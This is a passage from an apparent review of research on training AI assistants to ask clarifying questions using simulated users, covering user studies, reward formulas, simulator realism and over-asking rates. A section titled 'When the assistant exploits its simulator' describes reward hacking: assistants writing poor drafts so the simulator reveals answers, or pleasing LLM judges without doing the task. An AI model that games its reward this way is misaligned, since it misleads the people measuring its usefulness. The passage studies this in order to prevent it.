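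Participants' comments help explain the ratings. One complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", though another praised it for doing exactly what they asked. A user of the prompted model said it "asked me the same questions over and over", which fits the extra time people spent with it. This complaint suggests that telling a model to ask questions doesn't teach it which ones are still worth asking. One participant also had to repeat information they had already given the trained model, a milder form of the same problem.

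Another participant praised the trained model for "making you think of things you never thought of". The simulated user couldn't have rewarded this directly, because it already had the finished article and so had nothing left to decide. If the comment is typical, training with a simulated user that has the finished article can teach a model to ask questions that also help people who are still working out what they want. Wu and colleagues collected 180 positive and 180 negative comments across the three assistants but print only a few, so it is hard to tell how typical any of them is.

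The participants rated documents they had just spent about half an hour helping to write. Their opinion matters a lot for a personal statement, since they know best what they wanted to express. But the study includes no ratings from independent readers, so it can't show that the documents were better written. Someone who has answered many questions about a story may like it more because it contains more of their ideas, which is a real benefit, or just because they worked harder on it.

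The minimum of eight exchanges also affects the comparison, because someone who received a good draft on the second exchange had to think of at least six more things to say. This may partly explain why ratings of the untrained model fell later on. No assistant could save people time by finishing in three or four exchanges, so the time saved probably came from shorter replies. When writing documents for simulated users, the trained model produced about 20% fewer tokens than the untrained one, which leaves less to read and a shorter wait.

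The instructions also favoured an assistant that asks questions. Participants were told to share their notes gradually rather than paste them all in at once, so they withheld information much as the simulated user had. They were also told to make a genuine effort to answer the assistant's questions, whereas people outside a study can ignore a question or close the window. The guide for the ratings during the conversation listed useful follow-up questions as a feature of a good assistant, although raters were also meant to give low scores to one that needed repeated clarifications.

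### Hiding details and rewarding their recovery

Pranav M R and colleagues chose a task whose result they could check without asking participants for their opinion. They started with long descriptions of photographs, written by people. A language model split each description into separate details and wrote a yes-or-no check for each one. The researchers kept the 479 descriptions with at least 20 details, then hid between 1 and 15 details from each. A language model turned the remaining details into a request of one to three sentences.

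In one example, the request describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, with a light pole and two birds in the corner. The eight hidden details include the black horse and buggy on the sign, the direction they face and the blue sky behind. After its questions, the assistant writes a full description, from which another model generates the image. The assistant's score is

$$u = \frac{w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_k c_k}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}$$

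Here *k* is the number of hidden details, *w<sub>i</sub>* is the importance weight of detail *i*, and *c<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the assistant's description contains that detail and 0 if not. In the example, the horse and buggy have a weight of 0.9, and the direction and the sky have 0.7 each. The weights of all eight details add up to 5.4. An assistant that recovers only those three details scores 2.3 / 5.4, or 0.43. With equal weights, it would score 3 / 8, or 0.375.

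The score follows from the formula for *V*, the value of a question. Suppose an assistant could expect to recover 10% of the hidden details from the request alone, 30% after one answer and 45% after two. The first question is then worth 0.20 and the second 0.15. Their total, 0.35, is the final share minus the starting share. The starting share doesn't depend on the questions, so an assistant that maximises the final share also maximises the total value of its questions. This assumes the assistant uses the answers nearly as well as possible. The score has no penalty for the user's effort, so a long question scores the same as a short one that brings the same details.

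During training, every detail had the same weight, although the researchers' own example of the family breakfast and the furniture catalogue suggests that a detail's importance depends on what the picture is for. The reward didn't depend on the picture's purpose, so it couldn't teach an assistant to ask about the table only when the table matters. Pranav M R and colleagues found that scoring by importance ranked their assistants in the same order as equal weights. But a language model had guessed each detail's importance from the description, without knowing any user's purpose, so the check doesn't show whether the ranking would hold if importance reflected what users wanted the picture for.

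The trained assistant was the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. It had to ask exactly as many questions as there were hidden details. It held 32 conversations for each request, and training again favoured those that scored above the average of the 32. An assistant can guess some details, such as a blue sky, without asking. But such guesses earn little credit, because they raise the score of most of the 32 conversations and so raise the average too.

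On 78 new requests, with the simulated user answering every question, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained one 78.2%. Without any questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so the training didn't make the model better at guessing. The untrained model's questions were poor, since it asked between eight and nine per request on average and they raised its score by only 13 points.

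An assistant could get a result like this by finding questions that make the simulated user reveal a lot at once. The simulated user was told to give one detail at a time, never volunteer anything and deflect open-ended questions. A language model that checked the answers found an average of 1.06 hidden details in each, but two or more in 31% of them. Only 1% of the details came up without the assistant asking about them, though in 81% of cases it had named only the general topic, not the property it was missing. So the assistant got its score mostly by asking about the right things, and fairly broad questions helped.

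### Describing photographs to the trained assistant

Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the trained assistant with people, after registering their plan in advance. In each round, a participant saw a photograph and wrote a prompt to recreate it as closely as possible. The assistant asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop at any point. The image model produced a picture only after the questions ended, and the participant could not try again. Each participant played three rounds with the trained model and three with the untrained one, in random order.

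The researchers kept 456 rounds, played by 76 of the 79 participants. They lowered the minimum session length from the registered 30 minutes to 25, which affected only three people. To discourage rushing, they promised a $2 bonus that depended on how closely the images matched, but they paid it to everyone.

The researchers compared the assistant's final description, and the image made from it, with the original photograph and its full description. They measured similarity using a model that turns texts and images into lists of numbers, so that similar content gets similar lists. The table shows how much each similarity changed between the participant's first prompt and the final result. Identical content would have a similarity of 1.

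| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the exchange | 195 | 267 |
| Change in similarity: description to full description | +0.018 | +0.035 |
| Change in similarity: image to photograph | +0.0085 | +0.016 |
| Change in similarity: image to full description | +0.011 | +0.025 |
| Change in similarity: description to photograph | −0.020 | −0.010 |

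The trained model scored higher on all four similarity measures, and the differences are statistically significant. But on the last measure, both assistants' final descriptions matched the photograph less well than the participant's own first prompt. The researchers think this measure may be sensitive to a text's length and detail. That is plausible, but it also shows that similarity scores can differ greatly from what a person would notice. The researchers didn't ask participants to rate the images, so it is unclear whether anyone would notice the difference between two pictures whose scores differ by 0.0075.

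Pranav M R and colleagues put more weight on larger figures, an advantage of 0.034 for the descriptions and 0.014 for the images, which come from comparing rounds with the same photograph and the same number of answers. That comparison is risky because the assistant affects how many questions people answer. People who gave four answers to the trained model stayed longer than most of its users, while people who gave four to the untrained model left a little early, so the two groups may differ in patience or in how hard they found the photograph to describe. The averages in the table avoid this problem.

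The gains were much smaller with people than in simulation. Across all the simulated conversations in which the assistants could ask questions, training improved the similarity of the descriptions by 0.171 and of the images by 0.053. With people, the improvement was about a tenth as large for descriptions and a seventh as large for images. Differences between the two tests may explain part of the gap. In simulation, the researchers had removed details from the request, while half of the participants' first prompts were at least 74 words long and may have left less to ask about. The participants also answered fewer questions than the simulated user did.

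The assistant might also have learned to write better descriptions instead of asking better questions, since training adjusted both. The evidence is against this. In simulation, the trained model had no advantage when it couldn't ask anything. With people, it had no clear advantage in rounds with no answers or one, but a significant one in rounds with three to five. (These comparisons use the number of answers too, so they need the same caution.)

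### Why did people stop sooner?

Participants took 94 seconds less per round with the trained assistant, entirely because they answered fewer questions. In rounds with the same number of answers, the estimated difference was only 2 seconds, with a standard error of 31. Each additional answer added about 46 seconds with either assistant, so two fewer answers account for roughly the full 94 seconds.

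Exchanges with the trained model averaged roughly 95 words, compared with 40 for the untrained model. Both models were told to ask "one short clarifying question", but the reward didn't penalise length, and training made the questions about 21 words longer. People's answers also became about 17 words longer. The longer exchanges took no more time, which is a little surprising. One possible reason is that the trained model did less hidden reasoning before each question, so people may have spent less time waiting and more time typing.

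The trained model also asked different kinds of questions. The untrained model asked things like "What color are the lanterns?" or whether a statue was Roman or Greek, and people gave answers such as "Brown table" or "I think maybe gothic revival". The trained model more often asked what specific details to include in the background, the composition or the visual style. People then hedged less and wrote whole sentences, for instance that both cats were sitting upright and looking at the camera.

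Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough, which would mean that better questions lead to earlier stopping. But long, open questions are also more tiring to answer than a question about the colour of a lantern, so people may have stopped because they were tired. The researchers didn't record why people stopped or how demanding they found the questions, and they say that their measures don't show a lower mental load. Participants also couldn't see the description that the assistant would write, so they couldn't check whether it had enough information.

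People who stopped after two or three answers might have received better images if they had continued. Each additional answer was associated with a further gain of about 0.007 in the similarity of the description, about a fifth of the trained model's average gain of 0.035. But people who answer more questions may also be more careful in other ways, so the extra answers may not have caused the gain.

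Pranav M R and colleagues trained one version of the assistant with a patient simulated user and another with an impatient one, who was increasingly likely to stop as the conversation went on. For a request with ten hidden details, the impatient user had a 35% chance of stopping by the fifth answer. The researchers hoped this would teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first. But when tested with impatient simulated users, the version trained with the impatient user recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with the patient one. The impatient user's stopping point was set at random in advance, so a good question couldn't change it. If real people decide whether to continue based on how useful the questions seem, simulated users would have to do the same for an assistant to learn to account for that.

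A broad question such as "What should I include in the background?" is useful for almost any picture, so a fixed list of questions about the foreground, background, composition and style might work as well as the trained model. The comparison with the untrained model can't rule this out. If a fixed list did work as well, the assistant might still have learned something useful about how to ask people for descriptions, but this would be much simpler than learning which missing detail matters most to a particular user.

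### What to ask, and whether to ask

In the test with people, both assistants asked a question at every turn until the participant stopped them or they had asked 15. The study therefore tested whether training improved what the assistant asked, but couldn't show whether the assistant had learned when to ask.

Some evidence on this from simulation is less encouraging. When it could decide for itself whether to continue, the trained model asked a simulated user about 6.7 questions per request instead of 8.6, even though the user would have answered them all. As a result, it recovered fewer hidden details, with an average fall of between 7 and 13 points across the trained versions and types of user. This isn't surprising, because the assistant always had a fixed number of questions to ask during training, so it never practised deciding when to stop.

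CollabLLM chose whether to ask a question or write text, and people preferred the result. But every participant started with a plan the assistant couldn't see and was told to reveal it slowly, so there was nearly always something worth asking. An assistant that asked questions at every opportunity could have done well. To show that training teaches an assistant when to ask, a study would also need to include clear requests, which the assistant should carry out without asking anything.

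Both studies used models with 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and compared them with the same models without the training. Someone choosing an assistant would rather know how the trained model compares with a much stronger model given a good prompt. Training might help a stronger model less, because it may already ask sensible questions, or more, because it may make better use of the answers. In the earlier tests on bug reports, the 8-billion-parameter CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5, but those tests used a simulated user. Comparing models with and without training also can't show which features of the simulated user mattered, so a separate trial with 283 people compared different simulators.

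The participants who described photographs could also answer questions unusually easily, because the photograph stayed on the screen throughout. They could check the colour of a wall or the number of chimneys, much as the simulated user could consult the full description. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that people often have uncertain or changing preferences, and that they sometimes want the assistant to decide. Someone who asks for a nice picture for the kitchen may have no idea what should be in the background, and may be asking for help because they don't want to work it out.

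## Does a more lifelike simulated user produce a better assistant?

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the simulator matters by training several copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in the same way and changing only the simulated user. They built four simulators from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and gave each a short description of what a real WildChat user had wanted, such as converting a website to a PDF.

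| Simulator | First message | Later messages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The model makes it up | Role-play instructions |
| Real openings | The real user's | Role-play instructions |
| Personas | The real user's | Role-play instructions and a random persona |
| Fine-tuned | The real user's | Training on users' messages from about 269,000 conversations |

The role-play instructions came from CollabLLM. One persona is a user in a hurry who may answer a question with "just guess", and another mistypes about one word in five.

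Each conversation lasted at most five exchanges. Two LLM judges then scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores was the reward. The judges saw the description of what the user wanted, but the assistant didn't. Each assistant trained on roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

### What 283 people preferred

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The writing tasks were the same as in CollabLLM's study, but each participant worked with two assistants at once. Both assistants replied to every message, and their replies appeared side by side without names. The participant chose the better reply and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply for at least five rounds.

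The trial included the untrained assistant and the ones trained on the plain and fine-tuned simulators. At least 90 people judged each pair. A tie counts as half a win.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulator against no training | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9% |
| Fine-tuned simulator against no training | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator against plain simulator | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1% |

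Training on the plain simulator made no difference that people could detect, though the interval is consistent with a small benefit or a small harm. Training on the fine-tuned simulator helped, but people still preferred the untrained assistant's reply in about 42% of comparisons.

Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal and attentive to context, though some found its responses too long or too literary. They liked the complete, tidy drafts from the assistant trained with the plain simulator, but complained that its responses were stiff and full of bullet points.

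These are judgements of overall preference. Suh and colleagues don't report how many clarifying questions each assistant asked, either in the paper or in its appendices. The six comments they print are about length, headings and tone, and none is about questions. People may have preferred the assistant because it asked better questions, or because it asked none and wrote drafts they liked more.

The comparison method also put clarifying questions at a disadvantage. A participant shown a draft from one assistant and a question from the other had to choose between them before answering the question, much like the annotators whose ratings may have trained assistants to guess. If she chose the question, both assistants saw her answer, so a good question helped the other assistant as much as the one that asked it.

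### Openings, personas and size

The fine-tuned simulator used real opening messages while the plain one made up its own, so the trial with people can't separate the effect of real openings from the effect of fine-tuning. Suh and colleagues could separate them on WildBench, 1,024 tasks from real conversations that they had kept out of training. The assistant writes the next reply in each conversation, and language models that weren't used in training check it against a list of about 11 requirements.

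| Trained on | Requirements met | Win rate against no training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% | |
| Plain | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Fine-tuning the simulator seems to matter in its own right. Real openings account for 3.0 of the 7.9 points between the plain and fine-tuned simulators. With the same openings, fine-tuning added the other 4.9 points over ordinary role-play, and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 60% of direct comparisons.

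The evidence for personas is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The assistant trained with personas beat the one trained with real openings alone only 51.0% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. The personas changed the simulated user's manner, and in some cases how cooperative it was, but the same language model still played every part.

Suh and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, and the simulators ranked in the same order. This is reassuring because the margins of error account only for the choice of test conversations, not for chance variation between training runs.

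The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the plain one was largest in creative writing (12.9 points), role-play and editing. There was no clear difference in maths or coding. Suh and colleagues think success on problems with a correct answer depends mostly on the assistant's ability, while success on open-ended tasks depends more on following what the user wants.

A larger fine-tuned simulator also produced a better assistant, at least at the largest size. The win rate against the untrained assistant was 67.9% with a 7-billion-parameter simulator, 68.4% with 14 billion and 75.0% with 32 billion. For simulators with personas, Suh and colleagues switched to the newer Qwen3 models. The win rates were then 60.0% with 14 billion parameters and 63.3% with 32 billion, which they call no significant gain. But the assistant trained with the larger Qwen3 simulator beat the one trained with the smaller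 53.3% of the time, just outside the margin of error, so size may help a little. Even the smallest fine-tuned simulator did better than the largest prompted one, though they didn't try a frontier model as the prompted simulator.

They also found that simulators tended to produce better assistants if their messages were close to real ones in meaning and length, and if they ended conversations when people did. The prompted simulators almost never ended one. Resemblance in average word length and use of capital letters showed no such pattern. This fits the earlier suspicion that matching a person's style matters less than matching what they contribute to the conversation, but a handful of simulators is too few to establish it.

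WildBench scores a single reply, so it can't reward a question whose benefit comes later. A reply that only asks a question would probably fail most of the listed requirements. The benchmark also suits a simpler training method that uses no simulated user. Suh and colleagues trained another assistant by having the same judges score single replies to recorded WildChat conversations. This assistant met 61.0% of the requirements, about the same as the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator, and it beat all three assistants trained on prompted simulators.

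In whole conversations with five different simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored only 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 higher than this simpler one. Nobody tested the two assistants with real people. So for general chat, a poor simulator may be worse than none, and a good one has so far shown only a small advantage.

### Meeting an unfamiliar user

An assistant may do well with the simulator it trained on because it has learned that simulator's habits. Dialogue researchers in the 2000s checked for this by testing their systems on simulated users other than the one used in training. Suh and colleagues did the same and added a fifth simulator, fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations with newer assistants. The table gives the judges' average scores out of 100, with a row for each simulator used in testing.

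| Tested with | No training | Trained on plain | Trained on real openings | Trained on personas | Trained on fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

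The assistant trained on the plain simulator was nearly the best when tested with that simulator, but almost ten points behind when tested with the fine-tuned one. The assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator came first with every simulator, including prompted ones it had not been trained on. Testing each assistant only with the simulator it was trained on would have missed most of these differences.

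Suh and colleagues attribute the results to a mismatch between training and use. A prompted simulator reacts predictably, so the assistant practises in a narrow range of conversations. Real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. One unexpected message can lead to a conversation unlike any the assistant has practised. Its next reply may then be worse, which makes the conversation even less like those in training. If a simulator gives a reply that no person would give in 10% of turns, about 41% of its conversations will contain at least one such reply after five turns.

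Their results by turn fit this account. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, scores fell as conversations got longer, and fell faster for the assistant trained on real openings than for the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator. With a prompted simulator as the user, the gap between the two assistants hardly changed. People's preference for the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator also tended to grow in later turns, though the figures for each turn are imprecise.

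Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, give a mathematical version of the argument. Let *J* be the total reward an assistant expects to earn in a conversation of *H* turns. The difference between its value with real users and with simulated ones can't exceed

$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i$$

Here *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward for one turn, and δ<sub>*i*</sub> measures how much the simulator's probabilities for the next message differ from a real user's at turn *i*. A difference in the first turn counts *H* times because it can affect the reward for every turn, while one in the last turn counts once. If δ is the same at every turn, the limit is 15 δ*R*<sub>max</sub> for five turns and 55 δ*R*<sub>max</sub> for ten.

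Wang and colleagues conclude that the errors compound quadratically with the number of turns, but their formula gives an upper bound, and the actual difference may be far smaller. The bound is quadratic because it adds up a reward for every turn. With a single reward at the end, as in both teams' experiments, the same reasoning gives a bound that grows linearly.

The mismatch also can't fully explain Suh and colleagues' results. Training on the plain simulator raised the score by 12 points even when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, yet people saw no improvement. The two judges that gave these scores had also supplied the training reward, so some of the 12 points may come from the assistant learning what those judges score highly. That is a separate problem from learning the habits of a simulated user.

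Suh and colleagues propose testing assistants on simulated users they weren't trained with, as a cheap substitute for testing them with people. In their own study, this test correctly predicted that the fine-tuned simulator would produce a better assistant than the plain one, but it also predicted a large benefit from the plain simulator that didn't appear with real people.

### Why did CollabLLM's simulator seem to work?

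CollabLLM also trained its assistant on a prompted simulator, and people who used that assistant gave their documents more top scores than people who used the untrained model did. Suh and colleagues used the same role-play instructions, so the instructions can't explain why the outcomes differed, but much else differed between the studies.

| | CollabLLM | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 3 billion parameters |
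| Simulator | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen, 14 billion parameters |
| What the simulator knew | The finished article | A short description of the aim |
| Reward | Match with the article, brevity, interactivity | Helpfulness |
| Examples from a stronger assistant | Conversations by GPT-4o | None |
| How people judged | Each rated one assistant | Each compared two, reply by reply |

The results may conflict less than they seem to. In CollabLLM's study, 56.9% of people gave the trained model a top score, and 39.3% gave one to the model it was compared with. If you pair a random person from each group and count equal outcomes as half a win, the trained model wins 58.8% of the time, with an interval of roughly 50 to 67%. Suh and colleagues' interval for the plain simulator reaches 54.9%, so a true win rate of about 53% would fit both studies. Converting scores to win rates this way is crude, because being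 happy with a finished document isn't the same as preferring a reply.

If the difference is real, the reward is a plausible cause. CollabLLM's reward included a score for interactivity, and its participants found the trained assistant more engaging. Suh and colleagues' judges considered only whether a reply suited the user's aim, was useful and was clear. Suh and colleagues took this rubric from the CollabLLM paper, in which a judge scoring helpfulness preferred a complete but wrong function to the questions that led to a working one. Judging whole conversations should reduce that bias, but the rubric doesn't reward asking questions or penalise length. An assistant could therefore raise its score by writing fuller, tidier drafts, which is roughly how participants described the assistant trained with the plain simulator.

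Another possibility is that some of what people liked came from the example conversations by GPT-4o, not from practice with the simulated user. The published comparisons with people don't include an assistant trained only on those examples, so they can't show how much each contributed.

The model being trained may matter too. Wang and colleagues repeated CollabLLM's method with Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and tested it with a simulated user. Training raised the document score only from 32.2 to 33.1 and left maths accuracy at 82.3%. In CollabLLM's own tests, the Llama model had started at 11.0% in maths. A model that is already good at a task may gain less from this training. But Wang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and they instructed the untrained model to ask questions, which made that model harder to beat.

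The rating methods may also matter. A person who spends half an hour with one assistant can appreciate a question after seeing what it led to, whereas Suh and colleagues' participants chose between single replies. The assistants in that study also had to continue from another assistant's reply whenever a participant preferred it, which would hide some of the benefit of planning over several turns.

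One prompted simulator produced an assistant that people didn't prefer, while the use of another coincided with a modest gain. Any explanation for the difference is a guess, because no study has changed these conditions one at a time.

### When the assistant exploits its simulator

Simulator exploitation is when an assistant earns more reward by taking advantage of the simulated user's quirks, without becoming more useful to people. For example, if the simulator reveals half of the finished text whenever the assistant shows it a poor draft, the assistant can learn to write poor drafts.

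Wang and colleagues' experiment may include an example of this. They trained Gemma-3-4B on the document and maths tasks from CollabLLM, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model simulating the user. In one version, the simulator had only role-play instructions. In the other, they first fine-tuned it on example conversations, a step they call calibration. In the tests, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, played the user.

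| Assistant | Documents: BLEU | Documents: tokens | Maths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 2,470 | 82.3% |
| Trained on recorded conversations | 33.8 | 3,090 | 85.0% |
| Trained on the prompted simulator | 26.1 | 4,000 | 89.3% |
| Trained on the calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 2,270 | 91.5% |

The reward for documents was BLEU, the same measure used in the test. Training the assistant to raise this score with one simulated user lowered it with another, and the assistant's conversations became much longer. Wang and colleagues say that prompted simulators accept wrong work and reveal the answer too early. Only revealing the answer could raise this reward directly, since accepting a bad draft doesn't make it match the article any better. Their main results don't include the assistant's score with the simulator it trained on, so exploitation of that simulator is the likely explanation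 but unproven.

Calibration removed the loss on documents. The improvement in maths, from 89.3 to 91.5%, and the advantage on documents over recorded conversations are both within the variation between repeated runs.

The paper describes the example conversations as human, but according to its appendix, Qwen3-235B role-played the user in them, as it later did in the tests. Calibration therefore brought the training user closer to the test user, and the assistant did better. This supports the idea that a mismatch between the two does harm, but it isn't evidence about people, because no real user took part in either stage.

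A fine-tuned simulator can be exploited too. Suh and colleagues note that theirs learned from conversations with older OpenAI models. As an assistant changes during training, it may write replies unlike any in those conversations, and the simulator may then react unrealistically. They suggest starting from the middle of a real conversation and simulating only a turn or two, or retraining the simulator on new conversations between people and the improved assistant. The first option is cheap, but it would hide the benefit of a clarifying question that helps several turns later. The second adds back the cost of recruiting people.

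Another remedy is to make the reward harder to exploit. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (*LOGIGEN*, 2026) warn that an assistant whose reward comes from an LLM judge may learn to hold convincing conversations without doing what the user asked. They generated 20,000 tasks in which the assistant must change a database. They built the company's rules into the database, so it rejects forbidden changes whatever the assistant says. Training rewards the assistant for how closely the final records match the correct ones.

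After training, their 32-billion-parameter model completed 79.5% of the tasks in τ²-Bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, up from 40.7%. Both imitation of successful examples and reinforcement learning contributed to this gain. But as with other automatic checks, a simulated customer can still make the task too easy by revealing too much.

### Practising with more difficult users

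Making a simulator less cooperative can also make it harder to exploit. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator for this purpose. They first trained it to predict users' next messages from 21.2 million examples, then fine-tuned it on 2,155 conversations in which people had noted why they wrote each message and what they thought of the assistant's replies. It learned from these notes to write a private thought before each message.

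GPT-5.6 also searched those conversations for user behaviour that makes an assistant's job harder, and Phan and colleagues grouped the results into 13 types. The most common, at about 41% of cases, was judging an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned. The next most common, at 13%, was adding requirements after the assistant had made progress. Refusing to answer a clarifying question, or answering only part of it, made up 11%.

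In the last stage, the simulator practised these behaviours as a customer talking to a support agent, among other tasks. Its reward for this practice was

$$r = \frac{2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c}{5}$$

The scores measure whether the assigned behaviour appeared (*e*), whether it came at a suitable moment (*p*), how natural it was (*n*) and whether it fitted the scenario (*c*). Phan and colleagues halved the reward if the simulator described the behaviour instead of acting it out.

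They then trained one agent with MIMESIS as the user and another with an ordinary prompted GPT-5.5, both in the environments that Qian and colleagues had built. They tested the two agents with nine other simulated users, five of them general-purpose models and four built as simulators. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored 29.5 on average, and the one trained with GPT-5.5 scored 26.1. The MIMESIS-trained agent scored higher with all nine users, by between 1.5 and 4.6 points, even with GPT-5.6, which one might expect to behave more like GPT-5.5 than like MIMESIS.

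The published comparison doesn't include an untrained agent, so it doesn't show whether practising with GPT-5.5 helped, did harm or made no difference. It also can't separate the effect of realism from the effect of difficulty. Two thirds of the customer-support practice called for one of the 13 behaviours, but GPT-5.6 found only 862 instances in the 2,155 real conversations, so at most 40% of those conversations contained any. An agent might become more robust by practising with users who are more difficult than real ones.

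The evidence that MIMESIS is as difficult as real users may also be flawed. Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent completes 63.6% of τ-bench tasks with people and over 82% with three frontier models playing the user. But Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with people for an assistant built on GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap may exist because GPT-5.5 is a stronger agent than GPT-5.2.

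They also used the simulated user's private thoughts to generate advice for the agent. After a conversation, a coaching model reads one of the agent's replies, the simulated user's thought about it and the user's next message, then writes a short note on how the agent could have done better. If the thought is "I wanted this under 100 words, but it never asked", the coaching model might advise the agent to ask about length first.

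Training then compares how likely the agent finds each token of its original reply with and without the note. The token's weight in training is

$$g = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \pi(y \mid H, \text{note}) - \log \pi(y \mid H)]\big)$$

where *y* is the token, *H* is the conversation before it, π is the agent and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If β is 1, a token that becomes twice as likely with the note gets a weight of 2/3, and one that becomes half as likely gets 1/3. The agent doesn't see the note when it talks to users.

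Coaching raised the average score from 29.5 to 31.1 and again improved it for all nine users. But it only adjusts the weight of words that the agent has already written, so it can't reinforce a question about length, for example, until the agent has tried asking one. The advice also depends on thoughts that a model invented for an imaginary user. Phan and colleagues tested the agents only with simulated users, so we don't know whether real people would notice the difference.

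## How much asking is too much?

Researchers can measure both under-asking and over-asking if they first label each request as ambiguous or clear. The under-asking rate *u* is the share of ambiguous requests that the assistant answers without asking a question. The over-asking rate *o* is the share of clear requests that it asks about. The labels are only a rough guide to whether a question was worth the user's effort, because a wrong guess about an ambiguous request may be easy to fix.

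A single average of the two rates can be misleading. An assistant that asks about everything never under-asks and always over-asks, and an assistant that never asks does the reverse. Both are right half the time on average, but few people would find them equally useful. Which one is better depends on how common ambiguous requests are and how much each mistake costs:

$$C = q\,u\,c_u + (1-q)\,o\,c_o$$

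Here *C* is the average penalty per request, *q* is the share of requests that are ambiguous, and *c<sub>u</sub>* and *c<sub>o</sub>* are the penalties for omitting a needed question and for asking a needless one.

### CollabLLM on ambiguous and clear questions

Wu and colleagues measured both rates for a version of CollabLLM trained only on programming tasks. They tested it on Abg-CoQA, a set of conversational questions, each labelled ambiguous or unambiguous.

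| | Asked when ambiguous | Under-asking rate | Over-asking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 84.6% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 16.3% | 83.7% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 52.8% | 47.2% | 27.7% |

For every 100 ambiguous questions, training removed 36.6 mistakes. For every 100 clear ones, it added 18.1. If both mistakes cost the same, the trained model does better only when

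$$36.6\,q > 18.1\,(1-q), \quad\text{so}\quad q > \frac{18.1}{36.6+18.1} \approx 0.33$$

About 16% of the requests in CIGAsk's financial dataset are ambiguous. If each model's rates stayed the same, the trained model would make about 31 mistakes per 100 requests with that mix, and the untrained model 21. About 56% of the Google queries in AmbigQA are ambiguous, and with that mix the trained model would make 39 mistakes per 100 and the untrained model 51.

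Wu and colleagues emphasise the average accuracy over ambiguous and clear questions, which rose from 53.3% to 62.6%. That average weights both types equally, as if half of all questions were ambiguous. They also report F1 scores, which depend on the real mix and imply that only about 12% of the test questions are ambiguous. With that mix, the trained model made the wrong choice about whether to ask on about 30% of the questions, the untrained model on 18% and GPT-4o on 14%. So if asking needlessly is as bad as failing to ask when necessary, training made the model worse on this test.

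Training did teach the model something about when to ask, though. The trained model asked questions on 52.8% of the ambiguous items and 27.7% of the clear ones. If the untrained model had reached the same rate on ambiguous items by replacing some of its answers with questions at random, it would have asked questions on 49% of the clear ones.

The costs are rarely equal. In the two-meetings example, a question was worth 0.3. If answering it costs the user 0.05, failing to ask loses 0.25, while a needless question loses 0.05. A missing question is then five times as costly, and the threshold becomes

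$$q > \frac{18.1 \times 1}{18.1 \times 1 + 36.6 \times 5} \approx 0.09$$

The trained model would then be slightly better even on a test where 12% of the questions are ambiguous. If the user is busy and answering subtracts 0.2, failing to ask loses only 0.1, and the threshold rises to about 50%. The same training can therefore help one user but annoy a busier one.

### How often agents ask on long tasks

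When an assistant works alone for dozens of steps, a question may interrupt someone who has moved on to other work. A wrong guess also does more harm, because the assistant may build a lot on it. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models handle this trade-off, using complete instructions from three benchmarks with one or two details deleted from each instruction. MCP-Atlas tests the use of online tools, TheAgentCompany tests office work in a simulated software company, and SWE-Bench Pro tests code repair.

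To find out which details mattered, the researchers first had agents attempt each shortened task several times without asking questions. A deletion was "outcome-critical" if every attempt failed and "benign" if the agents reliably worked out the missing detail. The researchers then gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, played by GPT-4.1.

The table shows how often each model asked at least one question. An LLM judge reviewed the attempts that contained questions, and the last two columns show how many it flagged for asking too much or too little.

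| | Asked: tools | Asked: office | Asked: code | Too much | Too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% | 22% | 25% |
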